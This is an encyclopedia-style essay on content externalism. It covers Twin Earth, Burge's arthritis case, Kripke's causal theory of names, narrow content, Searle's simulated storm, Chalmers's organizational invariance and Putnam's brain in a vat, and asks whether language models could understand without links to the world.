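# Content externalism and whether understanding depends on links to the world

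## What it means for content to depend on surroundings

The content of a thought, word or internal state is what it is about and how it represents that thing. The belief that water is wet, for example, is about a certain liquid and represents it as wet. Content externalism, a view in the philosophy of mind and language, holds that content depends partly on the thinker's physical surroundings, community and past. Internalists hold that it depends only on what goes on inside the thinker. The modern debate began in the 1970s with the American philosophers Hilary Putnam, Saul Kripke and Tyler Burge. It raises the question of whether two systems could run identically inside yet differ in what they understand, and even whether one could understand something while the other understood nothing.

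People now ask this about language models, programs that produce text after training on very large amounts of it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a field still deeply divided over whether these models understand what they read and write, and part of the sceptical case is that their symbols aren't connected to anything outside language. This objection assumes that understanding needs such a connection, a philosophical claim older than the models.

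Some properties depend on more than what is inside the thing that has them. A mark on the skin is a mosquito bite only if a mosquito made it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content*, a surgeon who copied the mark exactly would not have produced a bite. Sunburn similarly has to be caused by the sun, but it is still on the skin. *Externalism About the Mind*, in the same encyclopedia, stresses that an externalist about content therefore need not place thoughts outside the head. The externalist claims only that facts outside the head help to make a state inside it a thought about water.

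### Internal duplicates

Philosophers state the disagreement in terms of supervenience. One family of properties supervenes on another when there can be, in the slogan from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind*, "no difference of one sort without differences of another sort". Internalists hold that any two possible thinkers who share all their intrinsic properties also share all their contents, whatever their surroundings. A penny's shape is intrinsic to it, unlike its being in someone's pocket. Externalists deny the internalist claim. Their view requires only one possible pair of intrinsic duplicates who differ in at least one content, so they can allow that many contents are the same in all duplicates.

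Internalists accept that surroundings cause what happens inside a thinker. Radiation can cause cancer, and cancer is still an internal condition. Externalists also cannot establish their view by pointing out that someone can know that it is raining only if it is raining, since knowledge requires truth and everyone agrees that truth depends on the world.

Burge's *Other Bodies* (1982) opens with another example that is too weak to establish externalism. Alfred looks at an apple and believes it to be wholesome. If the apple is replaced with one that looks the same but is rotten inside, his belief becomes false, though nothing in him changes. Burge holds that Alfred believes the same thing in both situations and merely applies it to a different apple. An externalist has to show that the content itself can differ between duplicates.

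Gertler (2012), in *Understanding the Internalism-Externalism Debate*, frames the issue in these terms too, but doubts that any way of drawing the line between internal and external will classify the familiar positions correctly. She recommends dropping the debate in favor of better-defined questions. Her doubt has less force in thought experiments that stipulate molecule-for-molecule duplicates than in cases where it is unclear what counts as part of the thinker.

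### Twin Earth

Putnam (1975) set out to produce a suitable pair in *The meaning of 'meaning'*. He imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that matches Earth in almost every respect and even has speakers of English. But there the liquid that fills the lakes, falls as rain and quenches thirst is not H2O but another compound with a long formula, which Putnam abbreviates to XYZ. Nobody can tell the two liquids apart at normal temperatures and pressures. Twin Earthlings call XYZ "water".

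He then moves the scenario back to 1750, before chemists on either planet could analyse the liquid. Oscar is a typical speaker on Earth and Twin Oscar is his counterpart. They match in appearance, feelings and inner monologue, and Oscar has no belief about his liquid that Twin Oscar lacks about his. Yet when Oscar says "water" he refers to H2O, and when Twin Oscar says it he refers to XYZ. (Reference is the relation between a word or thought and the thing it picks out.) If Oscar had called a glass of XYZ "water", he would have been wrong, though no one at the time could have shown it. The two men are in the same psychological state, but their words refer to different things. Putnam concludes that meanings "just ain't in the head", since psychological state alone does not determine reference.

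The argument depends on the claim that "water" already referred to H2O, and to nothing else, in 1750. Putnam's defence starts from how people explain the word. A speaker who points at a glass and says that this liquid is water conveys that anything counts as water if it is the same liquid as this. He also presupposes that the glass holds the same liquid as most of what his community calls water, so he takes the explanation back if it turns out to hold gin. Whether two samples are the same liquid is a scientific question, and in 1750 it was too early to know the answer. On this account, the chemists who later found H2O discovered what the word had already been referring to.

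The result also depends on what Earth happened to contain. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* notes, "water" would have covered both H2O and XYZ if half the lakes had held one and half the other. The twins' words would then have matched. Some critics reject Putnam's verdict even in his original story. Eddy Zemach objected that pointing at samples in 1750 could not have singled out H2O, and that Putnam stipulates that it did.

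A simpler problem is that human bodies are mostly water, so Oscar and Twin Oscar cannot be exact duplicates. Another of Putnam's examples avoids this. Suppose only an expert can tell aluminum pans from molybdenum ones, Twin Earth's pans are molybdenum, and the two names are switched there. An ordinary cook on Earth and one on Twin Earth could then be exact duplicates, even though the first means aluminum by "aluminum" and the second means molybdenum. This example also answers part of Zemach's complaint, because metallurgists on each planet can already tell the metals apart.

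Putnam was writing about words, and he even described the twins as having the same thoughts. *Other Bodies* corrects him on this. Burge's Earthling hopes that there is some water within twenty miles. His counterpart on Twin Earth has never encountered or heard of water, so he hopes that there is some XYZ. An internalist can try to turn this into another case of Alfred's apples by treating "water" as an indexical, a word like "here" whose reference shifts with the speaker's situation. Both men would then think the same thing, roughly "the watery stuff around here", and apply it to different liquids. Burge answers that an English speaker who travelled to Twin Earth and called XYZ "water" would be making a mistake, whereas one who said "here" would correctly refer to the new place.

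### Community and history

The Twin Earth case varies a person's physical surroundings. *Individualism and the mental* (Burge, 1979) keeps those fixed and changes how the person's community uses words. Its argument has three steps.

Burge imagines a man who has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis, including that he has had it for years, that it is worse in his wrists than in his ankles, and that stiff joints are a symptom. The man also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and he accepts the correction. Burge then supposes that the man had lived the same life, with the same bodily history and sensations, and had heard the same words, but in a community where doctors and dictionaries apply "arthritis" to a wider range of rheumatoid ailments, including some outside the joints. Nobody in that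 community has singled out arthritis with that word, so it is hard to see how the man could have acquired the notion. When he tells his doctor there that he has arthritis in his thigh, he expresses a different belief, and possibly a true one.

Deference connects the patient to arthritis, because he uses the word with whatever meaning his community or its experts give it. Putnam also relied on deference when he said that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two were exactly the same. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because other people could tell the trees apart. Burge thinks the point applies well beyond diseases and trees, to notions such as sofa and contract.

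Several critics resist the verdict. Tim Crane argues that the patient has the same dispositions in both communities and therefore the same concept, which covers ailments of the thigh. On his view, the patient in the actual community has merely attached the wrong word to it. Burge's best evidence against this is that the patient, when corrected, gives up his belief about his thigh and does not protest that he had meant something else. But Burge grants that someone who incompletely understands a notion also has some other content that more or less captures his understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* describes how critics use this concession to question why the patient should be credited with the dictionary's content as well.

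Kripke argued in his 1970 lectures, published as *Naming and Necessity*, that what a name refers to can depend on the history of its use. He rejected the theory that a name refers to whoever best fits the descriptions a speaker associates with it. Someone who hears of Richard Feynman in a marketplace might know only that Feynman is a famous physicist, and would have trouble telling him from Murray Gell-Mann, who is also a famous physicist. He still refers to Feynman when he uses the name, because he got it through a chain of speakers that leads back to Feynman. The chain begins with a baptism, in which someone fixes the name's reference by pointing or by a description. When later speakers learn the name, they must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from.

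A speaker need not know the chain through which a name reached him. Kripke imagines a man who got "Cicero" from people talking about the Roman orator but wrongly remembers getting it from Jones, who uses the name for a German spy. The man still refers to the orator. We can add a duplicate who has the same state of mind, including the same apparent memory, but who really did get the name from Jones. The duplicate refers to the spy.

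Kripke insisted that he was offering a better picture, not a full theory, and his own examples show why. A causal chain may link "Santa Claus" to a historical saint, but children who use the name probably do not refer to him. Someone who names a pet aardvark "Napoleon" because they like the sound has a historical connection to the emperor but does not refer to him either. The speaker must also intend to keep the name's reference. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) relies on this requirement to argue that externalism does not automatically give a language model's words a meaning.

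Past contact with a substance, whether direct or through other speakers, can also determine what someone thinks about after that contact ends. If someone moved Oscar to Twin Earth overnight, he would wake up still thinking about H2O and would misidentify the liquid in his glass as water. Many externalists expect his thoughts to shift towards XYZ only slowly, over years of dealing with it.

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) apply this externalist style of explanation to machines. In their example, a neural network gives a loan applicant a score of 550, and she asks what makes that number an assessment of her credit. They start from the idea that the answer lies in the network's causal history rather than its arithmetic, because programmers trained it to match the scores that human assessors had given in old cases. This is not a Twin Earth case, since other training data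 would have left different numbers inside the network.

### Wide content and narrow content

Content is wide if it depends partly on the thinker's surroundings, and narrow if internal duplicates must share it. Those who accept the Twin Earth argument agree that the ordinary content of "water is wet" is wide, but disagree about whether the twins' thoughts also have narrow content.

One reason to think that some content does not depend on surroundings is that Oscar and Twin Oscar behave alike. Each goes to the pump when thirsty, and it would be odd to need different psychological explanations for the two trips. Another reason comes from Kripke's puzzle about Pierre, who grows up in France believing, in French, that "Londres" is pretty. He moves to an ugly part of London, learns English there without translating, and comes to believe that "London" is not pretty, never realising that the two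 names refer to the same city. Judged by their wide content, his beliefs contradict each other, yet he has reasoned well. Perhaps, then, reasoning depends on a kind of content that the city does not determine.

Philosophers have found it hard to say what narrow content would be. One candidate is a description such as "the clear liquid that fills the lakes around here", but "liquid" and "lake" may themselves have wide contents. Jerry Fodor proposed that narrow content is a function from contexts to wide contents. The same state yields the thought that H2O is wet if the thinker grew up on Earth, and the thought that XYZ is wet if he grew up on Twin Earth. Robert Stalnaker and Ned Block replied that such a function is not true or false of anything, which makes it doubtful that it is content at all. Fodor later gave up the idea that psychology needs narrow content.

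David Chalmers continues to defend narrow content. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses how to identify an AI system's beliefs and goals from its internal states. Chalmers grants that externalism makes this harder, because inspecting the system will not reveal its wide contents, but he suggests that narrow content may be enough for many purposes. If he is right that all mental states have narrow content, then the thoughts of a mind cut off from the world would still have some content.

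### Which content, and whether any

"Externalism" refers to two theses that are easy to confuse. The weaker is that a thinker's surroundings help determine which content the thinker has. The stronger is that without suitable surroundings, a thinker has no content at all.

Twin Earth supports only the weaker thesis. Like Oscar, Twin Oscar has lakes, neighbours and a past, and he has thoughts about XYZ, many of them true. Changing the liquid in the lakes changes what he thinks about, but it does not show whether a thinker with no liquid, lakes or neighbours could think about anything. Burge's patient also has a genuine belief in either community.

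Individual cases can establish the stronger thesis, that a thinker without links to the world has no thoughts at all, only if every content is wide, meaning that it depends on the thinker's surroundings. Thoughts about water need a link to water or to people who have one, and thoughts about elms need a link to elms. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to thoughts that seem not to be wide, such as the bare thought that something exists, which it is hard to imagine any duplicate of a thinker lacking.

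Empty concepts cause trouble as well. Paul Boghossian describes Dry Earth, where our duplicates suffer from a lasting illusion that a clear liquid runs from their taps, and he argues that externalists have nothing plausible to say about what these people think. Gabriel Segal makes a similar point with real examples. Chemists once reasoned at length about phlogiston, which does not exist, and their concept helps to explain what they did. So a missing referent does not obviously leave a gap where a thought should be. (An externalist can reply that the chemists had plenty of other links to the world from which to build the concept.)

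Philosophers who hold the stronger thesis, or something near it, argue for it separately. Donald Davidson held that a creature can think only if it interacts with another creature and with surroundings they share. Gareth Evans and John McDowell defended a version limited to thoughts like "this is my cat". On their view, if there is no cat, the thinker has only a mock thought, which seems to have content but does not. Putnam's later argument about a brain in a vat concerns what such a brain could refer to. In a 2009 survey, 51.1% of analytic philosophers accepted or leaned towards externalism, but this is no evidence of support for any of these positions, since denying supervenience commits a philosopher to no more than the weaker thesis.

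### Having a content and understanding it

Both theses are about content, and having a content is not the same as understanding it. Putnam blurs this distinction when he writes that the Oscars "understood the term 'water' differently" in 1750. His story supports this claim if he means that they understood different things, but not if he means that one understood better than the other.

People show their understanding of a thing through their ability to explain it, draw the right inferences about it, recognise instances of it, and notice and correct mistakes. But a person can have a thought with a particular content while having very little of this ability. Putnam can think about elms but cannot recognise one. The man in the marketplace can wonder whether Feynman is still alive, even though he cannot explain a Feynman diagram. Burge's patient draws a bad inference about his thigh, though he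 corrects it once his doctor tells him it is wrong.

Greenberg (2010), in *Thoughts Without Masters*, calls this phenomenon incomplete understanding and uses it against what he takes to be the standard approach, which he calls the achievement view. On that view, to have a thought involving a concept is to be disposed to do something with the concept, such as make certain inferences or sort objects correctly. This implies that a thinker must fully grasp a concept to think with it at all, though most theorists make an exception for thinkers who defer to others. On Greenberg's own responsibility view, a thinker has a concept if he is answerable to the standard that goes with it, even if he is unable to meet that standard. Greenberg argues that a thinker can be answerable to a standard he is unable to meet even where no expert exists to defer to.

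If the achievement view is right, content brings understanding with it, and whatever removes content also removes understanding. If the responsibility view is right, however, links to the world and to other speakers could make a system answerable for its words while leaving it unable to do much with them.

The twins also complicate the idea that understanding is just a set of abilities. What goes on inside them determines what they would do, but their surroundings help determine whether it is correct. They draw inferences and give explanations in the same words, and each sorts liquids correctly at home but would go wrong on the other's planet. The same is true of Burge's patient, who would accept his doctor's correction in either community but has made a mistake in only one.

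### From externalism to relational understanding

The case for treating understanding as partly a relation to the world can now be set out in full.

1. Two internally identical thinkers can have thoughts with different contents, because their surroundings, communities or histories differ. (The weaker thesis.)
2. A difference in the content of their thoughts makes a difference to what they understand.
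3. So two internally identical thinkers can differ in what they understand.
4. A thinker without suitable links to its surroundings has no contents at all. (The stronger thesis.)
5. A thinker without contents understands nothing.
6. So a thinker without suitable links understands nothing, however good its internal workings.

Line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2, and line 6 follows from lines 4 and 5, but line 3 does not support line 6. Someone can accept that Oscar and Twin Oscar understand different things and still believe that a mind with no links to anything would understand something.

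Line 5 seems hard to dispute, because understanding is always understanding of something. The dispute over the second conclusion is mostly about line 4. Anyone who believes in narrow content will reject that line, since an isolated thinker would keep its narrow contents.

Line 2 is the step from content to understanding, and it is more open to dispute than it looks. A critic can accept everything Putnam says about reference and still hold that understanding is an organizational invariant, a property that survives any change that preserves the pattern of causal interaction among a system's parts. On that view the twins have the same understanding, and the difference between H2O and XYZ is a fact about their planets. An externalist will answer that a state hardly counts as understanding if it is not of water or anything else in particular. Twin Earth cannot settle the dispute, because both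 twins are well connected to their worlds and function well in them. Testing the step requires cases that keep a system's inner workings the same while cutting or restoring its links to the world.

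## The simulated storm and the kinds of property wetness could be

A computer can simulate a hurricane in detail without getting wet. Since the 1970s, philosophers have compared this to simulating a mind, and some have concluded that a simulated mind is no more a mind than a simulated hurricane is wet. How much the comparison shows depends on what kind of property wetness is. It could be a matter of physical makeup, a relation between a liquid and what it touches, or a relation to someone who feels it. If understanding resembles wetness, each of these gives a different account of what a computer would lack.

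### Where the storm comes from

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett discussed simulated hurricanes in his 1978 book *Brainstorms*. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, used simulated storms to argue against what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things. His main examples were programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. If a story said that a man's hamburger arrived burned and he walked out without paying, such a program could work out that he had not eaten it.

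Searle's main argument is the Chinese Room. He imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and rules in English for matching Chinese characters by their shapes. By following the rules, he passes out characters that people outside take for a native speaker's answers to questions about a story. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands no Chinese, so he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. The usual reply is that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors, and everything in the system would then be in him.

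Near the end of the paper, Searle asks why anyone thought a simulation of understanding would understand anything. He points out that nobody expects a simulated five-alarm fire to burn down the neighbourhood, or a simulated rainstorm to leave people drenched.

On its own, this shows only that a simulation does not automatically have the properties of the thing it simulates. David Reichert (2026), in *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument*, accepts this but denies that it is evidence against conscious computers. If "simulation" just means a fake, then it is trivially true that simulated consciousness is not consciousness. If the argument is that a simulated brain cannot be conscious because it is not a brain, it assumes its conclusion. Reichert borrows a counterexample from his colleague Shamil Chandaria. A computer simulation of a pocket calculator's hardware has no plastic case,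 but people can use it to do the same sums. So some properties carry over, and the storm example does not show whether understanding is one of them.

The dispute already took this form in Hofstadter's *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test* (1981), a dialogue between three students. Chris, a physicist, observes that a simulated hurricane does not tear up the machine's memory or flood the floor of the machine room. Sandy, a philosopher, objects that a sufficiently detailed program could include simulated people, and that to them the storm would be real and drenching. Chris replies that however wet it seemed to them, it would never be genuinely wet. Sandy suggests that outsiders need "computational glasses" to see the flood, which is there in the machine's memory as broken links and altered values. Chris complains that anything could count as a hurricane on those terms. Sandy eventually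 admits that it is pretty silly to call the simulation a hurricane, but maintains that thought is different because it is an abstract pattern that any suitable medium could support.

### Makeup, surface and perceiver

Part of the trouble is that Chris and Sandy mean different things by "wet". On the makeup reading, liquids are wet because of their molecules and how those molecules interact. Pat, the biologist in the dialogue, has something like this in mind when insisting that a hurricane has to be an atmospheric phenomenon. A simulated storm contains no liquid, only patterns of charge in a computer, and moving the computer or connecting it to something could not make the storm wet.

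Physicists who study wetting treat it as a relation between a liquid and a surface. They place a drop on a flat solid and measure the contact angle, which is the angle, taken through the liquid, at which the drop's edge meets the solid. A drop that spreads out has a small angle and one that beads up has a large one. Young's equation, named after the English scientist Thomas Young, relates the angle to three tensions:

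$$\gamma_{SV} = \gamma_{SL} + \gamma_{LV}\cos\theta$$

Here θ is the contact angle, and each γ is the energy needed to create a unit area of one kind of boundary: between solid and air (SV), between solid and liquid (SL), and between liquid and air (LV). For water and air at room temperature the figure is about 73 millinewtons per metre. On fairly clean glass a drop of water might settle at 20 degrees. The cosine of 20 degrees is 0.94, so the tension between glass and air must exceed the tension between glass and water by about 68 millinewtons per metre. On paraffin wax the same drop sits at roughly 110 degrees, which has a cosine of −0.34, so here the tension between solid and air is the lower of the two, by about 25. By convention a liquid wets a surface if the angle is under 90 degrees. The drop therefore wets the glass and does not wet the wax, although it is the same water. (The drop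 does change shape, so this isn't a pair of exact duplicates like Putnam's cooks.)

How well a drop wets a surface depends on the surface, much as what Oscar thinks about depends on the liquid in the lakes. Unlike Twin Earth, wetting also illustrates the stronger thesis that a thinker without links to its surroundings has no thoughts, since a drop floating in a spacecraft cabin touches no surface and wets nothing. But the floating drop still has the capacity to wet glass, and it has that capacity on its own. Anyone who models understanding on wetting needs to say whether understanding corresponds to actual wetting or to the capacity to wet.

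On this surface reading, the simulated storm does not wet the machine-room floor because no liquid touches it. It is less clear whether anything gets wet inside the program. An ordinary weather model divides the air into cells that may be kilometres wide and contains no drops or roofs, but a far more detailed model could contain both. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, suggest that simulated water could play the causal roles that make a virtual body float or salt dissolve, even though it is not a duplicate of H2O.

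Finally, something might count as wet if it would feel wet to a suitable perceiver. This reading best fits Sandy's defence of the storm. The rain is wet to the simulated people if they have experiences, and otherwise the program contains nobody for it to be wet to. This reading therefore can't help us decide whether a program can have a mind, because we would need to know that before applying it.

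The perceiver reading, applied to understanding, would make a system's understanding depend on someone who interprets it. Searle thinks computers do depend on interpreters in this way, because their symbols mean something only to the people who program and use them. But he denies that real understanding could work this way. If being a mind were up to the beholder, he argues, a beholder could treat people as mindless and hurricanes as minds.

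### Chalmers's test

In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, Chalmers (2012) offers a way to tell which properties a simulation will share with its target. He first says that a physical system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. More precisely, we divide the system into parts and match each part's possible states to the possible values of one component of the computation. The system implements the computation if, for every rule that takes an overall formal state and input to the next state, being in the matching physical state and receiving the matching input would reliably cause the system to enter the matching next state.

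To run a program, an object must be such that it would have followed the program's other steps if it had been in other states. Searle once argued that his wall could count as running the word processor WordStar, given a suitable interpretation. Someone might find a way to label the wall's states so that they happened to follow the program's steps for ten minutes, but the wall would also have to meet this further requirement. A computation with 1,000 components, each with ten possible values, has 10^1000 possible states. Each state imposes a requirement of this kind, and very few objects meet them all.

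The causal topology of a system is the pattern of interaction among its parts, whatever the parts are made of and however the connections between them work. An organizational invariant is a property that depends only on this pattern, so it survives if we move the system, stretch it, swap a neuron for a silicon chip that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, or replace a mechanical link in a telephone exchange with an electrical one. A property that can disappear under such changes is not an organizational invariant.

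Most properties fail the test. We can set an airplane down on the ground without changing its causal topology, but it will no longer be flying. If we gradually replace the parts of a digestive system with pieces of metal that interact in the same pattern, it will eventually stop breaking down food. A digestive system implements some computation, as every physical system does, but that computation isn't what makes it digest. Being a hurricane also fails the test, because a hurricane must involve wind and air. Chalmers therefore agrees with Searle about storms, but thinks this shows nothing about minds.

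Flying and digestion fail the test for different reasons, though, and Chalmers does not emphasize this. The airplane on the ground has all its original parts and materials, and has lost only its height. The metal stomach can stay where it was and be full of food, but it has the wrong chemistry. Flying therefore fails for the same reason as wetting a surface, while digestion fails for the same reason as wetness on the makeup reading. If understanding turned out not to be an organizational invariant, we would still have to ask whether it was more like flying or digestion.

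Chalmers thinks that most mental properties are preserved when causal topology is preserved, and he argues for this separately for psychological and phenomenal properties. We define psychological properties, such as learning and perception, by their causal role, meaning what produces them and what they produce. Two systems with the same causal topology have states that play the same roles, so they share these properties, as long as each stands in a suitable relation to its environment. Phenomenal properties concern what it is like to have an experience, and for these he uses a thought experiment about "dancing qualia".

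Suppose that a brain and a silicon system have the same causal topology but different experiences. If we replace the neurons with chips one at a time, somewhere in the series there must be two systems that differ in less than a tenth of their parts but have different experiences. We could then build the silicon version of the circuit in which they differ, install it alongside the neural version, and add a switch between the two. Flipping the switch would change the experience, perhaps from bright red to bright blue. But the causal topology is the same in both positions, so the system would have no way to notice, however often the colour changed. Chalmers considers this absurd and concludes that experience is an organizational invariant.

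Harnad (2012), in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, replies that Chalmers's story assumes what it is meant to show. If feeling is a physical property like heat, replacing parts could remove it. Nobody outside could tell, because Chalmers has stipulated that the system's behaviour stays the same, and the system itself could do nothing to reveal the difference. Harnad's diagnosis is that anyone can see that a simulated heart pumps no blood and that a simulated furnace heats at most a simulated house, but only the thinker can observe whether thinking is going on. Harnad's reply weakens the thought experiment, but it gives no positive reason to class thinking with heat.

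The dispute's importance for understanding depends on whether understanding has to feel like anything. If understanding consists in drawing the right inferences, recognising instances and correcting mistakes, it is a psychological property, and Chalmers does not need the switch.

Sharing a causal topology is much harder than sharing behaviour. Kanai and Ma describe a toy system with two internal variables, x and y, each 0 or 1. At every step, x takes y's old value, and y becomes 1 if exactly one of the old x and the current input is 1. The output is x. A machine with two registers that follow these rules has the same internal organization, and if someone resets a register by hand, the later steps change as the rules require. A huge table that lists the correct output for every sequence of inputs behaves identically from outside, but no part of it functions as y does. A program could therefore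 imitate everything a thinker says and still lack the thinker's causal topology.

### The exception for knowledge and belief

Chalmers makes an exception for mental properties that depend partly on the environment. A system that knows it is raining loses this knowledge if we move it somewhere dry. Belief is also an exception on externalist accounts like Burge's, where causal topology fixes only the internal contribution to the belief.

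He does not regard this as a problem for artificial intelligence. Computation has to supply only what a brain supplies, and a brain does not determine all of its owner's mental properties on its own. The brain and the environment determine them together, and computation and the environment could do the same. The internal contribution would include the narrow content of a belief, if beliefs have such content.

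This is a good answer to someone who thinks externalism favours brains over computers. If a brain and a computer have the same causal topology and the same links to the world, externalism gives no reason to prefer the brain. The answer is less helpful for a system without such links. An airplane in a hangar makes its full internal contribution to flying, but it is not flying. If narrow content exists, an isolated computation is in a better position than the airplane, because it already has thoughts of some kind. If not, its internal contribution may be no more than a capacity, like the floating drop's capacity to wet glass.

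### Arguments from physical makeup

Searle's own position is closer to the makeup reading. He thinks understanding is a biological phenomenon, and probably depends on biochemistry as much as lactation and photosynthesis do. He counts brains as machines, so he accepts that machines can think, and he leaves open whether Martians with a different chemistry could. He also allows that a digital computer could think, in the sense that brains both think and implement programs. He denies only that anything could understand solely because it runs the right program. The same program could run on water pipes, or on a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones, and he considers these the wrong kind of stuff.

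Chalmers replies that Searle confuses a program with its implementation. A program is abstract, but the circuits and voltages in a running computer act on one another, much as neurons do. If brains have meaningful states because of their causal organization, a computer with the same organization should have them too. Searle would deny that brains have them for this reason, but he does not identify the causal powers that brains have and water pipes lack. We can name the chemistry missing from a simulation of digestion, but nobody has identified what a simulation of understanding would lack. Understanding may still depend on what a system is made of, but the simulated storm provides no evidence that it does.

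Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, tries to rule out computation as a source of consciousness without first identifying the right material. He does not address understanding. He starts from the mapping between physical and computational states that every account of implementation requires. A transistor may settle at a stable voltage by itself, but in his view only a conscious agent, whom he calls a mapmaker, can treat a range of voltages as the single symbol "1". A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a physical change that makes no difference to the computation. One sequence of voltages could also stand for a melody, the same melody backwards, or a stream of stock prices, depending on the mapmaker's key. Lerchner concludes that computation presupposes consciousness and so cannot produce it.

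Lerchner uses wetness to distinguish physical emergence from what he thinks functionalists need. Wetness emerges from the physical interactions of H2O molecules, but a description of those interactions remains a description however complex it becomes. Similarly, a graphics processor that simulates photosynthesis makes no glucose. He does not restrict consciousness to living things, but holds that an artificial system could be conscious only because of its physical constitution.

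The melody example is weaker than it looks. Chalmers's account of implementation doesn't depend on what a system's states stand for, so reading the voltages as prices instead of notes doesn't change which computation the system implements. Chalmers also accepts that one system can implement many computations at once, which would be a problem only if every system implemented every computation.

Lerchner has a better point about how to group physical states, but it still seems to be a fact about a circuit that it responds in the same way to 2.0 and 2.1 volts, whether or not anyone calls both of them "1". Kanai and Ma build this into their account by requiring that the groupings make a difference to how the system itself responds to interference. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), who side with Lerchner and trace much of his case back to Searle, answer in *From Maps to Metabolism* that physical facts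 alone do not settle where to draw a system's boundaries or how to divide up its states. The question of which mappings to admit is still open even for people sympathetic to Chalmers. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) takes it up as part of an attempt to make his account more precise. But having to choose between several legitimate groupings does not mean that a conscious mapmaker must create them.

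Lerchner needs a further premise to get from consciousness to understanding, and he says that a cluster of data about red things is not a concept of red unless the experience of red anchors it. Someone could accept everything he says about computation and still reject this premise. He also grants that sensors and motors can connect a machine's symbols to things outside it, which solves the part of the grounding problem that concerns reference. But he objects that this connection does not create experience, just as a weather model does not become the atmosphere when it receives live measurements.

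### Which systems each reading excludes

The makeup and surface readings both explain why the simulated storm leaves the floor dry, so they are easy to confuse, but they have different implications for other systems. If understanding depends on makeup, a digital computer cannot acquire it by running a program, whatever cameras, tools or people we connect to it. A computer whose hardware happened to have the right physical powers could understand, but not because of its program. A living brain would meet the makeup condition even if it had never had contact with anything.

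If understanding depends on a relation, the results for these two systems may be reversed. The connected computer could understand if its links are of the right kind, while the isolated brain would not. A system's material would matter only to the extent that it affects which relations the system can have, just as wax and glass affect what a drop can do. Wetting requires present contact, but thought evidently does not, since Oscar still thinks about H2O after his move to Twin Earth. A relational view of understanding should therefore exclude a system only if it lacks suitable past contact as well as present contact.

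One can hold that understanding needs both the right material and the right links, just as wetting depends on both the liquid and the surface. But the two requirements need separate arguments. Asking whether connecting the computer to the world would help can show which one an objector has in mind. Searle says it would not, even if the computer controlled a robot, so a missing connection cannot be his main complaint. Someone who objects that a program has only ever dealt with symbols should say that it would help.

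An isolated computer is a poor test of these views, because both imply that it understands nothing. An isolated brain is a better test, because it has the material that Searle requires and, if Chalmers is right, the causal topology too. If it still understands nothing, the reason must be that it lacks links to the world.

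## The brain in a vat

In "Brains in a Vat", the first chapter of his 1981 book *Reason, Truth and History*, Putnam describes a living brain that has never had contact with a tree or a person. A computer feeds its nerve endings the signals that an ordinary brain gets from its body. We can suppose the brain matches some ordinary person's brain molecule for molecule, so it has both the material Searle requires and the right causal topology. Putnam argues that such a brain could not think that it is a brain in a vat.

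### The ant and the machine

The chapter opens with an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like a drawing of Winston Churchill. Putnam denies that the track is a picture of Churchill, although people can see it as one. It would not be one even if it matched, line for line, a picture that someone had drawn. So resemblance is not enough to make one thing represent another.

Putnam argues that thoughts are not about things by their own nature, so the lack of a thought behind the ant's track does not fully explain why the track fails to depict Churchill. He calls the opposing view a magical theory of reference because it does not explain how a thought comes to be about Churchill in particular. In one of his counterexamples, someone on a planet without trees finds a sheet of paper on which spilt paint has formed the exact likeness of a tree, and afterwards has a mental image just like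 one of ours. The image represents the strange object on the paper, not a tree. In another, someone who knows no Japanese memorises a speech in it and repeats it silently, while hypnosis gives him the feeling of understanding every word. He is still not referring to anything.

Putnam then considers a machine that passes Turing's imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. The machine has no sense organs or limbs, and its program isn't written to handle any. It can talk beautifully about the scenery of New England but could not recognise an apple in front of it. People have what Putnam calls language entry rules, which take them from seeing an apple to saying "I see an apple", and language exit rules, which take them from saying "I am going to buy some apples" to going to the shop. The machine can only go from words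 to other words, so Putnam concludes that it does not refer to apples.

Putnam grants that the machine has a link to apples through its programmers but thinks the link too weak. One of his reasons is that the machine's conversation would not change if apples ceased to exist. By that reasoning, a sailor months from land could not refer to apples either, since he too would go on talking about them after they had vanished. Yet he would be referring to them. The sailor, unlike the machine, has seen and eaten apples. Putnam also needs to explain why a link through other people is enough for the man in the marketplace to refer to Feynman but not for the machine to refer to apples.

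### The argument

Putnam thinks these cases all lack suitable causal contact with the thing in question. He therefore adopts a causal constraint on reference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* states this constraint as the principle that a word can refer to a thing only when suitable causes link the two. Putnam's own wording, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism*, is more lenient. He applies the constraint only to certain kinds of things, such as trees, and he also accepts contact with other things that we could use to describe them. For example, someone who has never seen a vat can refer to vats if he has come across containers and liquids.

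In Putnam's story, the universe has always consisted, by chance, of automatic machinery tending a vat full of brains. The machinery gives the brains a shared hallucination of ordinary life, in which they seem to talk to one another. Putnam says no scientist built the vat, because a scientist who had seen trees and written the program would have given the brains an indirect link to trees.

The argument about one of these lifelong vat brains runs as follows.

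1. The word "vat" refers to vats only if its use has a suitable causal connection to vats, or to things in terms of which one could describe them.
2. A lifelong vat brain's use of "vat" has no such connection.
3. So its word "vat" does not refer to vats.
4. So its sentence "I am a brain in a vat" does not say that it is a brain in a vat. If the sentence says anything, it concerns whatever the brain's words do refer to, such as parts of the hallucination.
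5. In the hallucination, the brain has a body and lives an ordinary life, so the sentence is false if it says something of that kind.
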